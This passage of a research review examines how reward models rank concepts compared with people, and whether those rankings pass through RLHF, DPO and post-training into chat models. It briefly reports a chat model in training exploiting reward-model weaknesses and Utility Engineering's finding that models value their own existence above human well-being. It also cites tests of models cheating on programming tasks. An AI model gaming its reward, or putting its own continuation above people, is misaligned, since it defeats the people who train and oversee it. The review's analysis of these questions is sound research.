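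Malik and colleagues chose this approach because they consider preferences too subjective to serve as targets. The original RewardBench, which the Oxford researchers used to choose their ten models, has a similar gap. It doesn't include diverse human preferences, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduces a rival benchmark. A high rank on RewardBench was therefore not strong evidence that a model shared people's tastes.

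Four of the ten reward models appear among the top scorers on RewardBench 2, with averages between 74% and 77%. These percentages can't stand next to 64.5% either, because choosing among four answers is harder than choosing between two. One can convert them roughly by extending the Bradley-Terry rule to four options. If the good answer is $s$ times as strong as each of three equally bad ones,

$$P(\text{best of four}) = \frac{s}{s+3}, \qquad P(\text{better of two}) = \frac{s}{s+1}$$

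A score of 77% on four options gives an $s$ of about 10, which corresponds to 91% on pairs, while 64.5% on pairs corresponds to about 38% on four options. The conversion does not account for large differences between domains. The same four models score 92–97% on safety but only 37–45% on precise instructions. Still, the models are clearly much better at recognising a good answer than at predicting how EloEverything's visitors rank concepts.

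The sixth domain, "ties", comes closest to the concept question because its prompts have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the gaps among the right answers small. By that standard, a good reward model should give "love", "freedom" and "music" nearly the same score as answers to what the greatest thing ever is, since none of them is wrong. Their order would then depend on tiny differences that the model's developers would prefer to eliminate.

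### Whose opinions do the scores match?

Survey questions are closer to concept judgements than mathematics is, and they come with better human samples. Elle tested seven reward models, none of them among the ten, on 493 questions from Pew Research's American Trends Panels. Respondents belonged to 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and political party.

Elle entered each survey option as a reply, then turned the scores into probabilities by dividing each $e^r$ by the sum for all the options. This gives the reward model a spread of opinion that one can compare with the public's. For questions with $N$ ordered options, such as "a great deal" down to "not at all", the agreement is

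$$A = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

averaged over the questions, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance: the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one spread into the other, multiplied by how many steps it has to move.

This measure can make agreement look high. Suppose people split 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four options. A reward model that gives each option 25% would score 0.83, and one that reverses the split, giving the options 10, 20, 30 and 40%, would still score 0.67.

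On a second dataset, PRISM, which records people's conversations with language models, the models' agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Elle used a different distance there, but the same caution applies because the probabilities depend on how widely a model's scores are spread. A model whose scores barely vary, like one of the ten in the Oxford study, would give all the options almost equal probability and would look moderate on any question that divides the public. Some of this range may therefore reflect the scale of the scores rather than the opinions.

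Elle focuses more on which groups each model matches best. The seven models ranked the groups similarly, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and less with some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

Shared opinions could explain this pattern, but so could flat scores. People at the political extremes tend to give one-sided answers, so any model that scores the options almost equally would match them poorly. Adding a baseline that gives every option the same probability would show how much of the pattern flat scores alone could produce.

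Elle tested three ways of prompting the models to adopt a group's views. All three had small effects, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the groups better without the instruction. Naming EloEverything's visitors in the concept prompt would therefore probably not bring the models' rankings much closer to theirs.

### Political statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, matched for style and length, and scored them with three open reward models. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, but the gap varied by topic. The regression coefficients imply that left-leaning statements led by about 1.4 points of reward on climate change, while right-leaning ones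 led by about 0.1 on taxes.

The researchers then trained their own reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using four collections of facts and three sizes of base model. They removed the little political content they found. Even so, in 11 of the 12 combinations, the models gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements. The data contained no political preferences from raters, so the lean must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from associations in the base model. Differences in wording between true and false statements might explain the result for one collection, but Fulay and colleagues found little sign of this in the other three.

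This supports the wider point that a reward model can rank things in ways no rater asked for. The study had no human sample, so it doesn't show that the models disagree with people. If EloEverything's visitors lean left, the same tendency in the models would raise their agreement with those visitors.

The left-leaning result from Fulay and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with Elle's results. Both studies include UltraRM and an OpenAssistant reward model built on DeBERTa, yet Elle's models are closest to Southerners with less education, who are not an obviously left-leaning group. However, Fulay and colleagues measured which of two statements scores higher, while Elle's measure also depends on how evenly a model spreads its probability.

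### Dialects and group words

*Rejected Dialects* tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench items and on versions of the same items translated into African American Language using fixed rules. Accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on average for the translated versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

All 17 models also scored the translated answers lower than the originals. Clumsy translation may partly explain this, since a second test, with 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, gave mixed results. Nine models scored the African American version significantly higher, six scored the mainstream version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The "human preferences" in the first test are RewardBench's original labels, so they don't show what speakers of the dialect would have chosen. A drop of 4 points is also small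 compared with the 35.5% of concept pairs that the ten models order differently from people.

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* is more relevant to the low scores of group words. The researchers trained reward models on votes from several Reddit advice forums, then put short statements of identity in front of answers. A Llama-based model trained on legal advice preferred an answer beginning "I am a woman." to the same answer without that sentence in 98.8% of cases. Putting the sentence in front of the worse answer in a pair lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points. Across the Reddit data, "I am black." also tended to raise an answer's score, and raised it more than "I am white." did.

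Models trained on Anthropic's data mostly gave higher scores to answers without a statement of identity, and they tended to score "I am black." lowest of the racial statements. This fits the idea that group words score low because of particular preference data, not because of reward models in general. The evidence that harmlessness training is the cause is weaker, because the statements affected accuracy much less when the researchers used only the harmlessness part of the data. Anthropic's answers are also machine-written, so "I am a woman." may score low there because it is an odd thing for a chatbot to claim.

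The same experiments seem to contradict the Oxford group's finding that a base model's preferences persist through about 100,000 comparisons. Before reward training, the base models had different preferences among the identity statements. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on Reddit forums with roughly 10,000 examples each, their preferences were similar. This may be because people on advice forums often mention who they are, so the votes contain plenty of evidence about such statements. Ordinary preference data rarely contain evidence about whether "freedom" should rank above "love", so the base model has more influence on that ranking.

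### Is knowledge the missing ingredient?

The low agreement on concepts could mean that the reward models haven't learned enough about the concepts, or that they have but their scores measure something else. The first explanation is unlikely for items such as "Human sexual activity" and "Black people", which the models rank thousands of places lower than people do. Positive words generally score higher than negative ones in the Oxford study's tests, and a model that picks the accurate answer out of four about three-quarters of the time has probably learned what sex and Black people are.

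Psychologists' word norms, which are average ratings from many people of how pleasant, concrete or familiar a word is, would allow a direct test. One could ask the chat models that the reward models started from to rate the same words, then compare both their ratings and the reward scores with the human norms. If the chat models' pleasantness ratings matched people's well and the reward scores didn't, the chat models would contain information about how pleasant people find words, and the reward would be measuring something else, such as whether a word makes an acceptable reply. Pleasantness isn't the same as worth, though, since many people would call chocolate more pleasant than vaccination and still rank vaccination higher.

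### People also disagree

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, offer a rough idea of how far human judges differ among themselves. In their method, language models answer the same question, and other language models judge which reply better fits a written list of values, for example on kindness. The researchers then fit a Bradley-Terry model in which each judge can weigh the values differently. Leaving ties aside, the chance that judge $i$ prefers a reply from model $j$ to one from model $k$ is

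$$P_i(j \text{ over } k) = \frac{e^{u_i \cdot v_j}}{e^{u_i \cdot v_j} + e^{u_i \cdot v_k}}$$

The vector $v_j$ describes how model $j$ behaves, and the "lens" $u_i$ describes what judge $i$ pays attention to. If every judge had the same lens, this would be the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with one score for each model.

Chang and colleagues also collected judgements from seven human volunteers and compared them with those of eight language models. Although everyone had the same written values to apply, two people's judgements were on average about as far apart as a person's and a language model's. EloEverything's visitors have no such list of values, so they could easily differ more.

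Seven volunteers is a very small sample, and the judges were chat models following a prompt, not reward models. The distances also depend on how the lenses are scaled, since doubling one coordinate of every lens and halving the same coordinate of every $v_j$ moves the lenses apart without changing any predicted choice. More importantly, EloEverything's ranking combines thousands of people, which averages out much of their individual taste. Two large crowds could agree closely even if their members don't, so we can't infer from the result whether a tau of 0.29 is close to the best possible.

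The studies therefore bear on the concept ranking in different ways:

| Comparison | Whose judgement | Bearing on the concept ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, AI-written stories | 46 crowdworkers | Supports it: learned taste carries over poorly to new material |
| *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* | Reddit voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers, through the training data | Supports it: the score of a group word depends on the preference data |
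| Fulay and colleagues | None | Supports a cause other than raters' choices, but not a gap with people |
| Fein and colleagues, Reddit stories | Reddit voters | Limits it: reward models can learn a crowd's taste from direct examples |
| Chang and colleagues | Seven volunteers | Limits it: some disagreement with people is normal |
| Malik and colleagues | Mostly checks of correctness | Measures something else: whether an answer is right or follows instructions |
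| Elle | Pew and PRISM respondents | Measures something else: how closely the spread of scores matches a spread of opinion |
| *Rejected Dialects* | RewardBench's labels | Measures something else: whether judgements survive a change of dialect |

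## Does the ranking pass into the finished chat model?

Most people use chat models and never see a reward model's scores, so an odd ranking matters mainly if training passes it on. Neither Oxford study trained a chat model on any of the ten reward models to test this. Christian and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that distorted scores "risk propagating" into chat models, and in the sequel they infer differences in chat models' behaviour from the reward models' ten highest-scoring tokens. A formula for the ideal result of reward training shows when that inference should hold, and other groups have measured how chat models change in practice.

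### The formula for reward training

A chat model trained only to get high scores would end up giving the top-scoring answer every time, even if that answer was junk that the reward model overrated. The penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the KL penalty after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler, is meant to prevent this. Training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

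where $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after training, and $r(y)$ is its reward. The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the cost of moving.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This is true only if $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi_{\text{new}}(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y))$ has the same value for every answer, which gives

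$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula from which Christian and colleagues derived their implicit rewards, but they multiply the reward by $\beta$, so their $\beta$ is 1 divided by this one. Here a large $\beta$ keeps the chat model close to its starting point.

Suppose a chat model names "love" as the greatest thing ever 50% of the time, "sex" 20% and "technology" 30%. The reward model scores them 4, −2 and 1, and $\beta$ is 2. Multiplying each probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ gives 0.5 × $e^{2}$ ≈ 3.69, 0.2 × $e^{-1}$ ≈ 0.07 and 0.3 × $e^{0.5}$ ≈ 0.49. Dividing each product by their sum gives new probabilities of about 87%, 2% and 12%.

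Keeping the old probabilities would earn an average reward of 1.9 with no penalty. Always answering "love" would earn 4, but the penalty would be 1.39, leaving 2.61. The new probabilities earn 3.55 with a penalty of 0.65, leaving 2.90, which is the best possible total. Other values of $\beta$ give quite different chat models from the same rewards:

| | "love" | "sex" | "technology" |
|---|---|---|---|
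| Before training | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| $\beta$ = 10 | 60.1% | 13.2% | 26.7% |
| $\beta$ = 2 | 86.7% | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| $\beta$ = 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Real training only approximates this result, because it works from a sample of answers and stops after a limited number of steps.

### Which errors in a ranking matter

Training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$, as dividing the formula for A by the formula for B shows. The effect therefore depends on the size of the gap between their rewards, which a ranking doesn't include. With $\beta$ at 1, the small Gemma-based model's narrow preference for "LOVE" over "felicity" would multiply the odds of "LOVE" over "felicity" by 1.09.

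The spread of the scores also has a large effect. In the Skywork reward model with a variance of about 12, two answers two standard deviations apart differ by about 6.9 points, which would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by roughly 1,000 if $\beta$ is 1. In the model with a variance below 0.001, the same distance would change the odds by less than 7%. Two reward models with identical rankings could therefore produce very different chat models, unless the developers rescaled the scores or adjusted $\beta$.

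Errors near the top of the ranking usually distort the chat model's answers most. If the reward model in the example lowered the score for "sex" from −2 to −8, the probability of "love" would rise only from 87% to 88%. If it raised the score for "sex" to 4, the chat model would answer "sex" 26% of the time.

An answer that the starting model almost never gives is also fairly harmless. With $\beta$ at 2, an answer with a starting probability of one in a billion would need a reward of about 35 to reach 1%. The Qwen-based reward model that scored "ERCHANTABILITY" highest would probably not teach a chat model to say it. Christian and colleagues are therefore right to concentrate on the highest-scoring tokens, but a place in the top ten doesn't show how often a chat model would use a token, because that also depends on the token's starting probability and how far its reward exceeds those of other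 likely answers.

For the same reason, the low scores of words such as "Jews" and "lesbians" would hardly change a chat model's answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. They could matter more when a good answer includes the group's name, as with the question of who celebrates Hanukkah. If naming the group lowered an answer's score by 2 points and $\beta$ were 1, training would cut the odds of naming it by a factor of about 7. But this calculation depends on the scores of complete answers, which a word's score by itself may not predict.

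A base model's leaning can affect the finished chat model through both the starting probabilities and the reward. Llama-based reward models favour words for freedom more than Gemma-based ones do, and the base models differ in the same way. Suppose a Llama chat model picks "freedom" over "love" 60% of the time before training with a reward model, and $\beta$ is 1. A reward model that scored the two words equally would leave the figure at 60%. A Llama-based one that scored "freedom" one point higher would raise it to 80%, while a Gemma-based one that scored "love" one point higher would lower it to 36%. Christian and colleagues similarly write that correcting the penalty "addresses only half the problem".

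### A perfect reward model would not be enough

The starting model can distort the result even if the reward model has learned people's preferences exactly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show this by applying the formula to two answers. If $p$ is the starting model's probability of choosing A over B, and $q$ is the probability implied by the reward model, then with $\beta$ at 1 the trained model chooses A with probability

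$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer coffee to tea and the reward model's scores reflect that split, but the starting model suggests coffee only 20% of the time. The trained model will suggest it 27% of the time. If the starting model never suggests coffee, the trained model won't either, whatever the reward. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

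The researchers looked for the ranking in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The starting models very often gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. A large gap between two long answers may therefore be weak evidence of which opinion the model is more likely to express, because either opinion could be worded in thousands of other ways. This is less of a problem with one-word answers.

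Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, which in theory makes the chat model's answers match the preferences implied by the reward model. They apply the new term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model and keep the old penalty for the rest. With $\beta$ at 1, this reduced their measure of the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. It also raised the average length of the answers from 108 to 254 and made the text somewhat less predictable. The standard method had barely changed the starting model, so much of the original mismatch probably came from that model.

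They want a chat model to reproduce people's spread of opinion, suggesting coffee 60% of the time if 60% of people prefer it. A developer might reasonably want the most popular answer every time instead. The starting model's leaning affects the result in either case.

### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chat model directly on recorded comparisons. DPO takes the implicit reward of the trained model relative to its starting model, $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{new}}(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y))$ plus a constant, and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula:

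$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}\right]\right)}$$

Training then makes the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, just as it does for a reward model.

If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the odds between them change by a factor of 4. With $\beta$ at 1, this corresponds to raters preferring A 80% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it corresponds to only 53%, and the odds would have to change by a factor of about a million to match an 80% preference. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further, as in ordinary reward training.

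DPO's formula doesn't use any of the ten reward models' rankings, but the rankings can still affect training through the data. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) points out that popular preference datasets often consist of machine-written answers scored by an existing reward model. A chat model trained on such data would indirectly learn that reward model's preferences.

### When chat models acquire their values

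Bhatia and colleagues also traced how chat models' opinions change during post-training. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their 550 questions covered 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and came from prompts that people had written for PRISM, some of which they rephrased as questions. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers supported the topic, opposed it or were neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

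The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a model to imitate example answers, and it changed the models' stances quickly. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised the supportive share by 15 points. These shifts fit the training data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

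The second stage used two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The researchers tried DPO, a variant called SimPO, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for training on a reward model's scores. They conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no value drift". That is somewhat too strong, because in their UltraFeedback results, support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. Most of the other shifts were 13 points or less.

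The likely reason is that the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same stance and differed in style. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against it. They marked the supportive answers as preferred in one version and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. With this dataset, DPO moved the small Llama model's stance on immigration strongly in the supportive version (a reported drift of 0.53) but only partway in the opposing version. SimPO's drift in the supportive version was 0.15.

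PPO changed the supportive share by no more than 2 points. These runs come close to directly testing whether a reward model's leaning passes into a chat model, because they used reward models trained on these one-sided comparisons. The researchers attribute the small effect to the KL penalty, and a smaller $\beta$ did allow more drift. The reward models may also have learned the stance poorly, which one could check by comparing their scores for supportive and opposing answers.

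For DPO, however, Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller $\beta$ kept the model closer to its starting point, which is the reverse of what the formula implies. Both could be true, because the formula describes a model trained to completion, but $\beta$ also scales each early correction. A model with a small $\beta$ may therefore not have moved far by the time training stops.

Another test comes from Murthy and colleagues, whose PPO runs used ArmoRM, the RLHFlow model among the ten. They asked chat models what a speaker would say about something, such as a friend's cake, that the speaker had privately rated from one to five stars. The models chose from four descriptive words and their negations, such as "not amazing". From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the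 two.

The experiment covered a Qwen and a Llama model, trained on either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's comparisons, with either DPO or PPO. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did in every combination of dataset and method. UltraFeedback increased that weight for both models, while Anthropic's data increased the weight on kindness. The same reward model supplied all the scores in the PPO runs, so the datasets' different effects there must have come from the prompts or from the supervised stage. In that stage, the models learned to imitate each dataset's preferred answers.

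The balance the models projected between kindness and informativeness followed a different pattern. On a scale from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative, all four PPO runs ended near 0.7, whereas DPO left Qwen close to 1 and Llama lower. ArmoRM may have moved all four PPO runs towards the balance it rewards most, which would be an example of a reward model's values passing into chat models. PPO itself could also be the cause. Repeating the runs with a second reward model would distinguish these explanations.

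Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* also provides some evidence. It compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The results were "remarkably similar" on tests of moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team had expected otherwise, and they caution that the finding may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

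If this also held for concept judgements, a reward model used in the later stages would have little influence on them. But the tests cover safety behaviour, not what a model values most. A reward model could also affect the supervised stage if developers use it to pick the example answers. Filtering out examples with undesirable properties may not be enough to prevent this. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly.

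### Do better reward models make chat models that people prefer?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* contains the most direct comparison of reward models by their results. The researchers trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on the choices of a different reward model. Two of those reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork's first 27-billion-parameter model, are also among the ten in the Oxford study.

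For each of 8,000 prompts, Llama wrote 16 answers and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-ranked answer became the rejected one. Llama was then trained on these pairs with DPO. Under this procedure, a reward model can only promote answers that Llama writes. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear among the 16 less than 2% of the time.

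Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chat models, then cast 12,190 votes. The results use a scale like Elo's:

| Reward model used in training | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B (highest of the nine) | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| ArmoRM | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B) | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron 340B (lowest of the nine) | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

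The best of the trained models would beat the original about 55% of the time. Training on the Skywork model's choices brought no measurable improvement, although that model ranked fifth on the RewardBench leaderboard when the Oxford researchers chose their ten. Among these nine reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a lower Arena score.

The best predictor of a trained model's Arena score was how often its reward model agreed with individual human choices between answers. A reward model's performance on its worst category of prompts also predicted the score better than its average performance did, perhaps because a chat model in training can exploit any weakness. Overall, the benchmark's correlation with the Arena scores was 0.77. With only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also had many measures to choose from,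 which tends to make the best one look better than it is.

Kendall's tau between reward models' and people's rankings of 20 chat models had almost no correlation with the Arena scores. This is not evidence against the Oxford study's use of tau, because that study compared rankings of concepts. It remains an open question whether a reward model that agrees with EloEverything's visitors produces a chat model that people prefer.

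The nine trained models would also be well suited to testing whether concept rankings pass from reward models to chat models. They share a starting model and training method, so asking each one many times to name the greatest thing ever would show whether its answers had moved towards the concepts its reward model ranks highest.

### Asking chat models what they prefer

Another way to look for a ranking in a finished chat model is to ask it to choose between two things at a time, as EloEverything does with people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 language models and 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked the model which of two events it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the events.

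They fitted the choices with a relative of the Bradley-Terry model in which each option has an average value $\mu$ and its own uncertainty $\sigma$:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. A good fit means the choices are close to a single consistent ranking.

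Larger models fitted better, and their choices were more consistent. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sets of three options formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems of their own as they grow, including some troubling ones, such as valuing their own existence above human well-being.

A model that always answers "A" would look exactly indifferent once the researchers average over both orders of the options. If larger models have less of this habit, their preferences will look firmer and more consistent, which could explain part of the trend. It can't explain the very low rate of cycles in the largest models, which do seem to have a fairly stable ranking for these questions. Researchers disagree about how stable such preferences are when the questions change, and Christian and colleagues cite Khan, Casper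 and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who call evaluations of this kind unreliable.

These rankings can't show whether chat models rank things as the reward models do, because the items and the question both differ. Mazeika and colleagues also warn against treating a reward model's scores as a chat model's own values.

The closest comparison is in the 2026 Oxford paper, where the Llama and Gemma chat models differed on freedom and love in the same way as the reward models built on them. In the chat models, this pattern accounts for about 22% of the variation not due to other effects, compared with about 17% in the versions before assistant training, by a rough calculation from the published statistics. Meta's and Google's post-training evidently didn't remove the difference. This shows that a base model's leaning can survive in a finished chat model, but it doesn't show that the leaning came from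 a reward model.

A better comparison would be to give chat models the pairs from EloEverything's list, in both orders, and use Kendall's tau to measure how well their rankings agree with those of the reward models and of the site's visitors. Doing this before and after reward training would show whether the chat models had moved towards the reward models or the visitors.

### How far this applies to current systems

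None of the ten reward models is a lab's production model, and their base models date from 2024. The companies that make the leading chat models may use better reward models, several at once, or different methods for different kinds of prompt. The formula can still indicate what to expect from the main alternatives.

For mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers using a program that checks whether they are correct. Two answers with the same reward keep the same relative odds. If the reward doesn't depend on whether a model prefers love to freedom, training would therefore leave that preference roughly unchanged, though training a network on one task can affect its behavior on others.

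AI feedback replaces human raters with a language model that compares answers, sometimes using a list of written principles, as Anthropic did for harmlessness in 2022. That model's leanings could then enter the preference data, just as a base model's leanings enter a reward model. Written principles might correct some of these leanings. A rule that an answer shouldn't lose points for naming a social group would address the low scores of group words, if the model applied it and the comparisons included enough examples. Developers are much less likely to write a principle that ranks love, freedom and technology, so the starting model would probably still strongly influence their order.
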